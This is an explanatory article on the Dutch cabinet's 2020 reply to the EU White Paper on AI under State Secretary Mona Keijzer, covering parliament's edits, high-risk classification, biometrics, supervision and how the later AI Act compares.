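# The Dutch cabinet's position on the EU's AI White Paper and the early AI Act debate under Mona Keijzer

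## What was the White Paper, and how did the Netherlands form its reply?

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (COM(2020)65), published on 19 February 2020, was the consultation document that led to the AI Act, the EU's AI law. The Commission is the EU's executive and drafts nearly all of its laws. When it thinks a subject may need legislation but has not decided what kind, it can publish a white paper, which sets out options and asks for comment but is not binding. The Commission invited member states, companies, researchers, civil society organisations and the general public to respond to this one, which did not cover military AI.

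The Commission wanted to increase the use of AI in Europe and reduce the harms of certain uses, and the White Paper devotes one half to each aim. The half on increasing use, the "ecosystem of excellence", covers investment, research and skills. The Commission put European investment in AI in 2016 at some €3.2 billion, against about €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia. It aimed to attract more than €20 billion a year in public and private money over the following decade. To get there, it proposed to revise its 2018 Coordinated Plan on AI (some 70 joint actions with the member states) and to help create research and testing centres. It also wanted a "lighthouse" centre to coordinate European research, networks of universities offering master's programmes in AI, and at least one innovation hub in every member state that specialised in AI and supported smaller firms.

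The other half, the "ecosystem of trust", concerns law. The Commission outlined a regulatory framework whose binding requirements would apply mainly to high-risk AI, which it proposed to identify by sector and by use. Its reasoning was partly economic. It expected people who trust AI to adopt it, and companies that know the rules to innovate without fear of breaking them. It also worried that member states would each make their own rules and so fragment the single market.

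### Keijzer and the letters of 2019

Mona Keijzer, a Christian Democrat, was the Dutch State Secretary for Economic Affairs and Climate Policy from October 2017 to 25 September 2021. A state secretary is a junior minister who answers to parliament for part of a ministry's work. Keijzer's part included telecoms and AI, and the parliamentary committee for economic affairs put its questions about the White Paper to her. Prime Minister Rutte (2021) informed parliament that he had proposed her immediate dismissal because statements she made in an interview about the coronavirus entry pass conflicted with recent cabinet decisions. The headline of Telecompaper's *Dutch telecoms state secretary Keijzer resigns* (2021) describes her departure as a resignation, although Rutte had proposed her dismissal. She was later deputy prime minister for another party, BBB, which she left early in 2026, according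 to Dagblad010's *Keijzer op bezoek bij NSC* (2026). She now sits in parliament as an independent, and on 3 December 2026 she announced a new social-conservative party, according to Nieuws.nl's *Mona Keijzer begint nieuwe sociaal-conservatieve partij* (2026).

The cabinet did not have to invent a position in 2020. In the Dutch government's *Kabinetsappreciatie witboek over Kunstmatige intelligentie*, the cabinet assessment of the White Paper, it named three letters of 8 October 2019 as the basis of its view:

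- The Strategic Action Plan for AI, or SAPAI, was the national AI strategy, with actions on research, skills and the use of AI by business.
- The letter on safeguards against the risks of data analysis by government came with guidelines for public bodies. They require algorithms that officials can explain, test and audit, and information for the public about them.
- The letter on AI, public values and human rights dealt with the opportunities and risks of AI for fundamental rights.

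Like the three letters, one on growth and two on protection, the reply to Brussels deals with both subjects. The cabinet began by commenting that the White Paper's two ecosystems cannot do well without each other.

The cabinet had few disagreements with the Commission on the excellence half of the White Paper. It called the increase to €20 billion a year necessary and backed the plans for research networks. It mostly asked that new European bodies connect with what the Netherlands already had, such as the Dutch AI Coalition of more than 300 companies, research institutions and public organisations, and five regional hubs that help manufacturers digitise. It also wanted the security sector added to those the Commission considered promising. Any EU spending had to fit the budget already agreed for 2014–2020, and the cabinet would not prejudge the talks on the next one.

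### The calendar of the reply

The Dutch cabinet and parliament had agreed a separate procedure for replying to white papers. The cabinet first sends parliament a provisional assessment, and parliament has 30 days to respond before the cabinet finalises the text that goes to the Commission. The Dutch reply was therefore not a BNC-fiche, the standard note in which the government tells parliament its view of a new Commission proposal. The cabinet did write BNC-fiches that spring on the Commission's general digital strategy and its data strategy, both of which had come out with the White Paper.

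On 20 April 2020 Keijzer, Grapperhaus and colleagues (2020) sent the provisional assessment to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. Three ministers and two state secretaries signed the letter: Keijzer first, then the ministers for Justice and Security, for Legal Protection and for the Interior, and the Interior's state secretary. The assessment is therefore a joint cabinet position, and none of it can count as Keijzer's personal opinion.

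The thirty days from 20 April ended on 20 May. The European Commission had planned to close its consultation on 19 May, one day too early for the Dutch timetable, but it moved the date to 14 June. The VVD (Rutte's liberal party), the CDA (Keijzer's Christian Democrats) and GroenLinks (a left-wing green party in opposition) used the time to send in questions, which the economic affairs committee collected in the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2020). On Friday 12 June, two days before the consultation closed, the same five cabinet members, including Keijzer and Grapperhaus, sent parliament the final version and announced that it would go to the Commission.

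The cabinet's answers to the three parties are hard to find because they are behind the wrong title page. The cover of the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2020), number 35 212 no. 4, describes questions from the justice committee to the MP Jan Middendorp about a paper on human control of algorithms. It dates the questions to September 2019 and the answers to 10 June 2020. The pages after the cover contain the exchange about the White Paper, with questions that match the economic affairs committee's list. Because the dates on the cover belong to the Middendorp file, they don't show when the cabinet answered. It must have answered before 12 June, since it promised changes to a text that was not yet final.

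### What parliament changed

The VVD and the CDA asked mostly about speed and competition. The VVD wanted to know whether the cabinet's "learning approach", which means looking for problems through research, experiments and pilots before deciding on new law, would slow down the introduction of AI. The cabinet expected the approach to speed up adoption by building trust. The VVD also asked how the cabinet would keep legislation from costing Europe ground against the United States and China. The cabinet replied, rather oddly, that for now there was only a proposal for legislation, and that it would keep asking the Commission to give it priority. In the same set of answers, it told GroenLinks that nobody could yet say whether the Commission would propose additional legislation at all.

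To the CDA, which wondered whether countries that care less about privacy innovate faster, the cabinet replied that it saw no direct relation. Money, digital infrastructure and good universities mattered more. The CDA also asked where the figure of €20 billion a year came from. It came from the Commission's own earlier calculations, the cabinet answered, and American investment was around the same level; for Asia there were no reliable figures. (The Commission had printed one in the White Paper, the €6.5 billion for 2016, which it took from a McKinsey report.)

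GroenLinks instead asked the cabinet to rewrite parts of the assessment. A comparison of the Dutch government's April and June versions confirms that the party obtained new text on three subjects. Each time, the cabinet adopted the theme but left out the most concrete part of the request.

GroenLinks had pointed out that both the White Paper and the April text left out the long-term effects of AI. In June the cabinet added to its list of concerns that it is important to keep in view the long-term effects on democracy, the rule of law, the labour market and the economy, and that legal frameworks must be able to protect these interests over time. GroenLinks had also wanted the cabinet to ask the Commission for continuous research into these effects, but the June text does not include that request.

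GroenLinks was also worried about government's own use of AI. It thought the Commission was urging public bodies to start quickly without mentioning the risks. It wanted the public sector to use AI only as part of a broader strategy with goals set beforehand, and never merely to save on staff. The cabinet promised to stress "once more" that officials must first consider whether AI is the right means or whether something less intrusive would do, although the corresponding section in April had no such sentence. The sentence it then added was about whether AI is "a proportionate means" for the given context and purpose. A lawyer may well read the search for a less intrusive alternative into "proportionate", but the cabinet no longer spelled it out, and it left out the points about strategy and staff.

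The third and longest addition is a new section on international aspects. GroenLinks had noticed that the White Paper has such a section and the Dutch assessment did not. It asked the cabinet to request a Commission strategy on companies, products and services from outside the EU that do not meet the European approach. In the new section, the cabinet repeated its April call for the Commission to take the lead in adapting international rules and trade agreements that touch on AI. It described Dutch work in two committees of the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation, one of which was studying whether an international legal framework for AI was feasible. It also advised the Commission to bring its own proposals to bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the OECD, where it would meet countries with very different ideas about AI. On foreign companies and products, the cabinet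 said only that it had already asked the Commission for conditions that protect European norms and values.

GroenLinks asked whether the cabinet would stress in the assessment that civil society and academics should take part in European AI governance. The cabinet answered "yes" and explained how the Dutch AI Coalition was involved, but the governance section in June added nothing new on participation.

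The cabinet made other edits between April and June, and a few of them alter the meaning:

- In April it wrote that a lack of transparency in AI can affect fundamental rights. In June it wrote that AI can affect them, which covers far more.
- In April the learning approach was to map problems "ex post", after the fact. In June this became "among other things ex ante", so beforehand as well.
- In June it added that an extra legal instrument might also help to protect fundamental rights other than non-discrimination.
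- For AI trained on unlawfully obtained data, it now wanted clarity about the consequences for using such systems, in nearly the words of its answer to the CDA.

Nobody had explicitly asked for the first two changes, and they may have come from the ministries themselves. Another can be traced with some confidence to the VVD, whose members had asked what the cabinet meant by one highly specialised "digital innovation" per member state. The cabinet had left out the word "hub", which appears in the June version.

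### The working document of May 2020

While parliament dealt with the assessment, the cabinet also pressed the Commission on timing. The Commission was revising its work programme because of the pandemic, and a draft moved the follow-up to the White Paper from the last quarter of 2020 to the first quarter of 2021. On 26 May, the Dutch government published a working document on the digital side of the EU's recovery plans. Petitjean (2020), in *Post-pandemic recovery must give a strong focus to digital sector*, reported that the government opposed the postponement and wanted Brussels and the national governments to proceed with the White Paper's plans "without delay".

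The Dutch government's *Non paper EU respons digitalisering in herstelstrategie na COVID 19* (2020) is a Dutch-language version, apparently a draft. The cabinet meant it as input for the Commission and for the discussion before the European Council of 18 and 19 June. Its main message was that the EU should hold on to the digital priorities of February. The draft also repeats the learning approach almost word for word from the assessment: experiments first, then existing law, and new law only if necessary. So the cabinet was asking the Commission to hurry with its plans while arguing that pilots should show whether legislation was needed. Its answer to this tension was that the pilots should deliver results quickly, though it set no date for them.

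The objection did not restore the old timetable. In its answers to parliament, the cabinet already expected the Commission's follow-up in the first quarter of 2021. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, ten months after the final Dutch reply. The European Parliament and the member states adopted it in 2024 as Regulation 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August of that year and applies in stages.

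## Which AI did the cabinet want to regulate?

The Dutch cabinet wanted binding rules for high-risk AI and was content with voluntary labels for the rest. It asked the Commission for an instrument with a "narrow and clearly defined scope" because it feared over-regulation. It had not yet worked out how to decide which uses of AI that scope should cover.

### Risks and gaps in the law

In *Government assessment of White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, the English version of the final text, the cabinet agreed with the Commission about the risks of AI, which can affect the rights to non-discrimination, free expression and private life and make such rights harder to enforce.

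The cabinet wrote most about discrimination. It thought that bias in AI systems, or the unconscious prejudices of their developers, could unintentionally exclude groups. In its answers to parliament, it described a model that predicts salaries from job level and seniority. Sex is not one of the variables, but women have so far tended to hold lower-level jobs, so the model can still disadvantage them. Postcodes can similarly indicate ethnicity.

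The VVD asked which risks the cabinet hoped to remove through legislation. Besides discrimination that a system keeps reproducing, the cabinet mentioned liability for self-learning systems that operate autonomously. The European Commission had used a self-driving car to illustrate the liability problem. Someone injured by such a car has to prove that it had a defect and that the defect caused the injury, which is difficult when nobody can trace how the software reached its decision. Still, the cabinet saw no urgent need to change liability law, because it considered the EU's Product Liability Directive flexible, as its wording is not tied to any particular technology.

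Opacity also makes the law harder to enforce. If an algorithm rejects a job applicant, the applicant and the authority investigating the complaint may both be unable to find out how the decision was made, and so whether it was legal. The cabinet wrote that the issue was the "potential effectiveness" of the existing standards, not the standards themselves.

The cabinet saw gaps in the law and added one to the Commission's list. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies only to the processing of personal data, but an AI system can harm people without processing any. The cabinet gave no example, but a municipality could, for instance, use neighbourhood statistics to decide where to send its fraud inspectors. Residents of some streets would then face more checks even though the system held no data about any of them. Where the GDPR does apply, the cabinet thought that its rules did not always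 fit the specific risks of AI. It also found equal treatment law sometimes unclear.

Elsewhere in the assessment, the Dutch government cited a 2019 study of government algorithms in which supervisory authorities reported no legal gaps. The cabinet did not explain how the two statements fit together, but both can be true, since an authority may have all the powers it needs to enforce rules that don't cover every harm.

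The reply does not discuss loss of control over AI, in which a system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot correct or stop it. The closest topics it covers are liability for self-learning systems and the long-term effects that GroenLinks had asked about. The European Commission's list of main risks did not include loss of control either, and its White Paper described the behaviour of AI products as "largely defined and constrained by its developers".

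The cabinet gave three reasons for making rules at EU level:

- Separate national rules would fragment the market and give companies unequal conditions.
- AI crosses borders, so national regulation was not an obvious choice.
- A national law might conflict with EU rules on the free movement of data, personal or otherwise.

The cabinet wanted exceptions for the state's security work. It wanted national security to remain a national competence, and it wanted the police, prosecutors and intelligence services to keep their separate data protection regime and to have a similar one under any new AI law. This is a large exception, because the Commission had named law enforcement and the courts as areas where AI may affect citizens' rights most directly.

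### The learning approach

The cabinet did not want to go straight from these risks to a new law. Its learning approach has three steps:

1. Use research, experiments and pilots, within existing law, to find out whether and where problems arise with AI applications, their training data and the processes around them.
2. See whether existing instruments can solve those problems. These include policy, guidelines and the laws already in force.
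3. If new law turns out to be necessary, decide whether it should be generic, covering all of AI, or specific to one application.

Suppose a pilot showed a recruitment tool ranking women below equally qualified men. The second step would be to check whether equal treatment law, perhaps with better guidance, is enough to stop this. The cabinet would consider a new rule only if the law fell short, and would then have to choose between a rule for recruitment tools and a general rule against biased training data.

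The cabinet wanted the learning to continue alongside a risk-based law, so that someone would keep track of the risks of particular applications and whether the law addressed them.

The cabinet told the VVD that this approach would speed up AI, but offered no evidence. The party probably had little to fear anyway, because the pilots take place under existing law and companies can go on introducing AI while others study the results. However, the approach can easily delay legislation.

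GroenLinks pointed out that people who learn make mistakes, and asked how the cabinet would find and correct those mistakes quickly. The cabinet's main example was its 2019 guidelines for public bodies, which it was trying out with the organisations that would have to use them. The trials were meant to show whether the guidelines help to prevent or correct errors, and the cabinet would tighten them where necessary. The cabinet also mentioned the Dutch AI Coalition, which evaluates its programmes while they are running and tries to create test settings in which finding a flaw is "no shame" but a strength.

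This is a reasonable way to improve guidelines, but it does less for people harmed by errors in the meantime, or by errors at companies that take part in no trial. The cabinet did ask for accessible complaint procedures in the assessment, partly to find unintended effects quickly. But when GroenLinks asked whether it would urge the Commission to make transparency legally enforceable, the cabinet did not answer in the exchange that the Tweede Kamer published.

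The learning approach is harder to reconcile with the cabinet's calls for the Commission to hurry. The cabinet told the VVD that one can establish whether additional legislation is necessary, and in what form, only after going through these steps. Taken literally, that leaves no reason to prioritize a legislative proposal.

A looser version, also found in the assessment, works better. Some gaps are visible without a pilot, such as the GDPR's failure to cover non-personal data. The cabinet already agreed with the Commission that an additional instrument could be useful if it built on existing law and added a few specific points. Pilots could then help fill in the requirements and later test whether they work. The cabinet probably meant something like this, since it asked for quick results so that legal safeguards could follow in time, but it never said so clearly.

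Differences between the Dutch and English texts add to the uncertainty. In the original, the Dutch government wrote that it needed to act "actief" (actively) against the risks to fundamental rights, and that an "additioneel instrument" might be valuable. The English version has "decisive action" and an "additional legal instrument". *Protecting fundamental rights and public values* (2021), a later summary by the Dutch Interior Ministry (BZK), omits the conditions and states that the Netherlands supports the Commission's position that further regulation is needed to secure fundamental rights.

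### Two conditions for high-risk AI

The European Commission proposed that an AI application should generally count as high-risk only if it meets two conditions:

- **A listed sector.** Someone uses the application in a sector where significant risks are to be expected. The law would contain a complete list of such sectors, and the Commission suggested healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector.
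- **A risky use.** The way people use the application within that sector is itself likely to cause significant risks. Signs of this are legal or similarly serious effects on someone's rights, a danger of injury, death or major damage, and effects that people cannot reasonably avoid.

As exceptions, the Commission would always treat AI for recruitment, AI that affects workers' rights, "remote biometric identification" and "other intrusive surveillance technologies" as high-risk. It was also considering adding some uses that affect consumers.

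The Commission gives hospital appointment scheduling as an example of a system that fails the test. Healthcare would be on the list, but a scheduling mistake does not normally do enough harm to justify legislation. A system that looks for tumours in scans meets both conditions, because it is also used in healthcare and a missed tumour can kill the patient.

Hiring tools are harder to classify this way because every sector recruits. A tool that a clothing chain uses to reject applicants would fail the first condition, however unfair its decisions, and is high-risk only because of the exception. The Commission's need for an exception in such an obvious case suggests that sectors were not a very good place to start.

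The cabinet supported the idea of two cumulative conditions but thought the boundaries between sectors would be very difficult to draw, especially for an application that passes through several stages of development and use. Sectors and parts of government also increasingly work together. If a hospital, an insurer and a municipality share a system, it is not obvious which sector the system belongs to.

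The cabinet's second objection was that similar applications could fall under very different rules. It again gave no example, but software that predicts who will fall behind on payments would be one. Such software might be high-risk at a social security agency, because the Commission thought social security could be on the list of high-risk sectors, but exempt from the requirements at a private lender. The cabinet saw little sense in such differences, because the law was supposed to protect European values "regardless of the sector".

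Finally, the cabinet expected companies to categorise their products strategically. If much depends on the category, a company has a reason to describe its product as belonging to an unlisted sector. The cabinet thought this would make the law less certain for everyone.

As an alternative, the cabinet was considering generic legal requirements for all high-risk applications, possibly with additional requirements for each high-risk sector. This would help with the payment software, because the agency and the lender would both have to meet the generic requirements if the use itself was high-risk. Sector boundaries would determine only who had to meet the additional requirements.

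The cabinet would not specify which uses of AI were high-risk. It complained that the Commission's criteria were unclear but offered none of its own. GroenLinks shared the cabinet's doubts about using sectors to identify high-risk AI and asked when parliament could expect the details. The cabinet replied that several ministries were working on them and that it would not anticipate the outcome. GroenLinks had also suggested considering a ban on applications with an extremely high risk. The cabinet said it agreed with the party's thinking on risk but did not mention a ban.

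### The dispute over biometrics

The cabinet disagreed with the Commission more openly about biometric identification, which means recognising people by physical features such as the face or fingerprints. The Commission wanted to treat it as high-risk in every case. In the assessment, the cabinet agreed that it can be risky, but wanted to establish first which applications were high-risk. It also asked to discuss the Commission's definition during the broad public debate that the Commission was planning.

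GroenLinks asked about the difference. The cabinet replied that facial recognition has many uses and that some carry little risk. Its example was unlocking a smartphone, which is optional and hardly threatens anyone's privacy or freedom. It argued that the "high-risk" label should apply to risky applications rather than automatically to a whole technique. It gave the same answer about deepfakes (realistic fake videos made with AI), which GroenLinks thought might deserve the label automatically.

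The principle is sound, but the example of a phone that recognises its owner does not count against the Commission. The European Commission had written about *remote* biometric identification, which a footnote defines as establishing the identities of several people at a distance, in a public space and continuously, by comparing them with a database. The footnote distinguishes this from authentication, in which a system checks whether one person is who they claim to be. Recognising a phone's owner is authentication, so the Commission's exception did not cover it.

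The cabinet needed an example of low-risk remote identification in public to show that the Commission's category was too wide, but it did not give one. The Commission had made the cabinet's argument easier by admitting that the effects on fundamental rights vary considerably with the purpose, context and scope of the use. The cabinet's point about definitions was reasonable, since "other intrusive surveillance technologies" could cover a very wide range of technologies.

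Others in the Netherlands wanted to go further than the Commission. The Rathenau Instituut (2020), a think tank with an independent board and funding from the Dutch science ministry, argued that a risk-based approach should not stop governments from banning some technologies. It said facial recognition in public spaces raises such grave ethical questions that a ban should remain possible. The cabinet asked for a debate about such uses but did not mention a possible ban in its reply.

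The institute also wanted every AI system, including low-risk ones, to pass the proportionality test that the European Court of Human Rights has developed. Under this test, the system must be suitable for its goal, its benefits to society must outweigh the infringement of rights, and there must be no way to reach the goal without that infringement. One reason was that a low-risk system can become riskier later, for instance when someone finds a new way to exploit the data it collects. The cabinet asked for a proportionality check only in its comments on AI in the public sector.

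The cabinet and the Rathenau Instituut were closer on legal certainty. The cabinet expected companies to approach the categories strategically, and the Rathenau Instituut had observed that developers facing unclear law do not necessarily follow its strictest interpretation.

The Dutch jurists' committee for human rights, NJCM, sent the Commission its own response on 14 June. According to Liberties' *NJCM responds to EU White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, the committee concentrated on human rights and considered privacy, equal treatment and a fair process most at risk. The cabinet had named the first two but not the third, although the Commission had listed the right to a fair trial. The committee had a narrower task than the cabinet, which also had to weigh the interests of Dutch companies.

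### High-risk AI and biometrics in the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, does not require a system to belong to a listed risky sector before it can count as high-risk. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do. Or it may have one of the particular uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

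The three examples are classified much as they were in 2020. Ordinary hospital scheduling is still not high-risk, although Annex III includes systems that decide which emergency patients to treat first. The tumour detector will usually be high-risk because it is a medical device. The hiring tool is now high-risk without an exception, because Annex III lists recruitment.

The payment software is now treated differently, because Annex III of the AI Act covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness. A private lender is no longer exempt from the requirements because of its sector. The cabinet had wanted this, but the Netherlands did not necessarily bring it about. Many governments and organisations responded to the White Paper, and negotiations on the law itself took three years.

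The Act did not remove all the problems that the cabinet had described. Its high-risk list includes AI that sets prices for life and health insurance but not for car insurance, so similar systems can still face different rules. Companies also retain some influence over how their systems are classified. A provider can exempt a system listed in Annex III by concluding that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this judgment, and cannot use the exemption if the system profiles people.

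Annex III lists remote biometric identification as high-risk but excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. Unlocking a phone is therefore not high-risk. The cabinet wanted this, but the Commission had already made the distinction in its footnote before the Dutch replied. Deepfakes are not high-risk as such either, though the Act requires people who publish them to disclose that the material is artificial, with some exceptions.

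The Act also contains bans, which neither the White Paper nor the Dutch reply had proposed. *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, a guide by the digital rights network EDRi, lists those that took effect in early 2025: some police uses of live remote identification in public spaces, emotion recognition at work and in education, some biometric categorisation, and collecting facial images from the internet for biometric databases. These bans are closer to what GroenLinks and the Rathenau Instituut had in mind in 2020. The ban on live identification has exceptions, such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, but each member state decides whether its police may use them.

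## What duties and what supervision did the cabinet want?

The Dutch cabinet accepted nearly all the duties the European Commission wanted to attach to high-risk AI. It had more reservations about how to check that companies and public bodies fulfil these duties. It preferred existing procedures and supervisors to new ones, and thought self-regulation might sometimes be enough.

### Requirements for each phase

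The Commission's list began with training data, which had to be broad enough to cover the situations in which a system would be used and representative enough to prevent discrimination. Developers would have to keep records of this data and of how they built and tested the system, and tell users what the system could and could not do. The system had to be accurate and able to handle errors. People had to oversee it in a way that suited its use. For example, an official might have to approve each rejection of a benefit application, while a self-driving car might need a stop button. Remote biometric identification would have its own requirements.

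In its assessment, the Dutch government was generally positive about this list and did not comment separately on human oversight. Keijzer had mentioned the main difficulty with oversight in a committee debate on AI on 12 March 2020. According to the edited transcript, the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2020), she said that people tend to follow a computer program and that it takes behavioural scientists to make sure someone really weighs the decision.

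The cabinet's main request was for duties to follow the life cycle of an AI system, an approach it took from an OECD expert group. Lawmakers would set the requirements for each phase, from design and testing to everyday use, and decide what supervisors should check. The Commission already wanted to give each duty to whoever could best deal with the risk, and the cabinet thought the phases would make clear who that was. For instance, the developer of a recruitment tool can check its training data, but only the employer can see which applicants the tool has rejected after a year of use.

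Public bodies often buy AI from companies, which makes it harder to say who is responsible. The cabinet wanted the tender and the contract to specify who must protect fundamental rights during design and, for self-learning algorithms, during use. The public body could then hold the company to account, and citizens could hold the public body to account.

The cabinet also wanted people to be able to reconstruct how an algorithm had been used, which requires more than a stored copy of the algorithm. If a municipality stops someone's benefit after a computer gives them a high risk score, a judge may need to know which version of the model produced the score, which data went into it and what the official did with the result. This was a useful addition because the records on the Commission's list mostly covered how developers build and train a system. The AI Act now requires high-risk systems to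 log events automatically, and the organisations that use them must normally keep those logs for at least six months.

GroenLinks asked whether the cabinet took transparency to mean only an explanation of the algorithm or also disclosure of its source code and training data. In its answers, published by the Tweede Kamer, the cabinet chose explanation. It argued that even experts can struggle to understand a complex model from its code, so the public gains more from a plain-language account of how a result came about. Its policy on source code for the government's own software was "open, unless", with exceptions for national security and for confidential work such as criminal investigations. GroenLinks also asked whether a supervisor should always be equipped to understand a system, but the cabinet did not answer.

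The police and the security services would keep their separate position. The cabinet wanted everyone who trains an AI system to have a legal basis for using personal data. For the police and prosecutors, that basis would be the EU directive on data protection in law enforcement instead of the GDPR.

### Sensitive data against discrimination

The cabinet's most unusual request was to give developers more freedom to use sensitive data. They would be allowed to process data on matters such as ethnicity, religion or health while building a system, as far as this was necessary to counter discrimination.

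The cabinet's example of a salary model, which can disadvantage women through their job level, shows why developers might need data on sex. Leaving sex out of the data does not prevent the problem and makes it harder to find. A developer who knows which people in the data are women can compare the predictions for women and men, see which variable causes the difference and correct it. Without that information, the developer sees only job level and seniority, which look neutral.

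The GDPR does not prevent this check, because sex is not one of its special categories of data. It does prohibit processing data on ethnicity, which is a special category, unless an exception applies. A developer who suspects that postcodes are acting as a proxy for ethnicity may therefore be unable to find out. The same problem arises when facial recognition makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups than with others. The cabinet wanted the debate on biometrics to cover the use of sensitive data in developing such systems.

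The CDA asked what safeguards would come with this permission. The cabinet answered that a law would have to create the exception and set strict requirements, but it named only one requirement, that developers use the data only where necessary to counter discriminatory effects. It did not say who could see the data or when developers would have to delete it. GroenLinks asked how the idea fitted with the GDPR, and the cabinet referred it to the same answer.

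The purpose limit matters because some MPs wanted to go much further. In the March debate, the independent MP Van Haga argued that privacy should matter when people apply AI and should not hinder research beforehand. Buitenweg of GroenLinks replied that this would let people collect anything, including children's school grades, and think about privacy only at the end. The cabinet's proposal was much narrower, but part of Buitenweg's objection still applies to it, because someone must first collect the sensitive data, and a file of job applicants' ethnicity can leak whatever its purpose.

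### Assessment, labels and liability

A conformity assessment checks that an AI system meets the legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. The Commission wanted one for high-risk AI, and the cabinet saw the benefit because organisations would have to think in advance about the quality and effects of their systems. But it preferred to build on existing instruments, such as the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires before risky processing of personal data. The cabinet argued that companies and supervisors had to be able to carry out the assessment. It also asked the Commission to look first at the consequences for innovation and competitiveness and to clarify the regulatory burden. It added that self-regulation "may also be an option".

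The GDPR's assessment would have been a weak substitute. An organisation describes the processing it plans and judges the risks to the people concerned. It does not have to prove that a system is accurate or that the training data are representative, and it usually consults the supervisor only if it cannot reduce a high risk. The assessment also covers only personal data, while the cabinet had pointed out that AI can do harm without using any. The cabinet would have had to extend the assessment considerably, but did not explain how.

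GroenLinks, which supported the Commission's prior assessment, saw the contradiction and asked how existing instruments and self-regulation fitted with the cabinet's admission that the law had gaps. It also asked when self-regulation would be acceptable. The cabinet replied in a single sentence that self-regulation could be an option, and that it would explore for which applications and situations when it worked out its approach to risk. It did not answer the first question.

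Dutch policy at the time relied heavily on voluntary tools. The 2021 progress letter *Voortgang AI en algoritmen*, which Keijzer signed with three colleagues, lists fifteen frameworks and instruments for algorithms, some still in development. Only the GDPR's impact assessment was already mandatory. The voluntary ones included a guide to preventing discrimination at the design stage, which the cabinet had announced in its reply to the White Paper, and a human rights assessment for public bodies that Utrecht University was developing.

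In 2022, after Keijzer had left, a new cabinet was no more specific about self-regulation. The government's scientific advisory council, the WRR, had observed that self-regulation is common while a technology is new, because few people feel any urgency yet, and that government has to take control once use spreads. In its response, *Kabinetsreactie WRR-rapport ‘Opgave AI’*, the cabinet agreed that government should steer and set rules where necessary. It still counted self-regulation and soft law among its instruments and saw no point in making broad choices between them in advance.

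The AI Act ended up between the two positions. Providers of most systems on its high-risk list carry out the conformity assessment themselves, but the requirements are binding and providers can be fined.

For AI that is not high-risk, the cabinet supported the Commission's idea of a voluntary label that producers award to their own products. It thought this suited the learning approach, but kept standards and certification open as alternatives. Such a label is weak if nobody checks it, so the Commission wanted the label's requirements to be binding on any company that chose to use it. The AI Act does not include the label and encourages voluntary codes of conduct instead.

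The cabinet saw no urgency on liability but, in line with the learning approach, was willing to consider changes for particular situations. The EU went further in 2024 with a new Product Liability Directive, which explicitly covers software and, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets a court presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. This presumption addresses the opacity problem that the Commission had described in the White Paper. The Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in September 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

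### The watchdog debate of 12 March 2020

The committee debate took place three weeks after the White Paper appeared and more than five weeks before the cabinet sent parliament its provisional reply. Keijzer was the only member of the government present, so the record contains her own defence of Dutch policy.

The CDA, Keijzer's own party, and its liberal coalition partner D66 had earlier called for an "algorithm watchdog", and the CDA's Amhaouch asked what she now thought of the idea. He mentioned algorithms that discriminate against women in recruitment, or that pick out people with a migration background in fraud investigations because of the neighbourhood they live in. He had no detailed plan for the watchdog and said his party wanted to test whether it was feasible.

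Keijzer opposed a single AI watchdog. She argued that organisations in every sector use AI, so the watchdog would have to understand all of them and would become a "moloch", a monster of an organisation. The Netherlands already had many supervisors. The data protection authority (AP) oversaw privacy, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights oversaw equal treatment. The courts would at some point have to decide whether the government had given proper reasons for a decision based on an algorithm.

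Buitenweg, who had worked at the institute, doubted that it ever examined algorithms. She asked whether the two bodies really looked "under the bonnet". Keijzer did not say that they did. She replied that what is forbidden offline is also forbidden online, and that the institute would have to study the matter if someone complained. She was arranging a meeting with the institute's chair to find out how this worked in practice.

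She then gave an economic reason for taking discrimination seriously. Citizens are also consumers, she argued, and consumers do not use technology they distrust. The cabinet's written reply also linked trust to the use of AI. This is a sensible argument for supervision in general, but it offers less protection to people who cannot go elsewhere, such as those applying for a benefit.

Buitenweg's best objection was that people often don't know they have anything to complain about. A rejected job applicant sees only one decision, but someone would have to compare hundreds to discover that an algorithm rejects women more often. Buitenweg asked what supervisors could do without waiting for a complaint. Keijzer called this an incredibly interesting discussion but did not explain how a supervisor would find a hidden bias. She moved on to facial recognition and wondered aloud whether the public interest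 might justify banning the sale of glasses that identify passers-by.

Moorlag, of the Labour Party (PvdA), also wanted a watchdog but thought it would act too late, since it tests algorithms afterwards. He pointed out that even a phone plug carries a CE mark, and suggested certifying some kinds of AI beforehand. He expected companies to welcome the certainty, and thought certification could be voluntary, or mandatory in certain cases. Amhaouch was wary of piling up new certificates, and said that everything begins with the values of the people who write the software. Buitenweg later asked Keijzer about mandatory certification for high-risk AI but got no reply.

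Öztürk, of the DENK party, asked for a supervisor that could examine the government's AI before and after use. He argued that a new field like AI should have a specialised authority, as financial markets do. Keijzer referred him to the human rights institute and the courts, and said that the people who build algorithms must be aware of discrimination.

Keijzer was right that a supervisor needs to know the sector, since someone who can judge a credit model may know little about tumour scans. But this is mainly an argument against an authority that would do all the supervision itself, and a much weaker one against a small authority that helps the sectoral supervisors and looks for problems that fall between their remits.

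The childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, soon tested the existing system. In July 2020 the AP concluded that the tax authority had used applicants' nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, including in a system that selected applications for extra checks. An existing supervisor could therefore examine the tax authority's systems, but it did so only after the affair had become public, when the harm had been going on for years, which was Buitenweg's point.

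### The 2019 study and the motions of June 2020

In its written reply to the Commission, the cabinet supported more cooperation at EU level but did not want a separate Dutch authority. It wrote that existing supervisors should already be able to carry out the conformity assessment, and cited the 2019 study in which those supervisors had reported no legal gaps.

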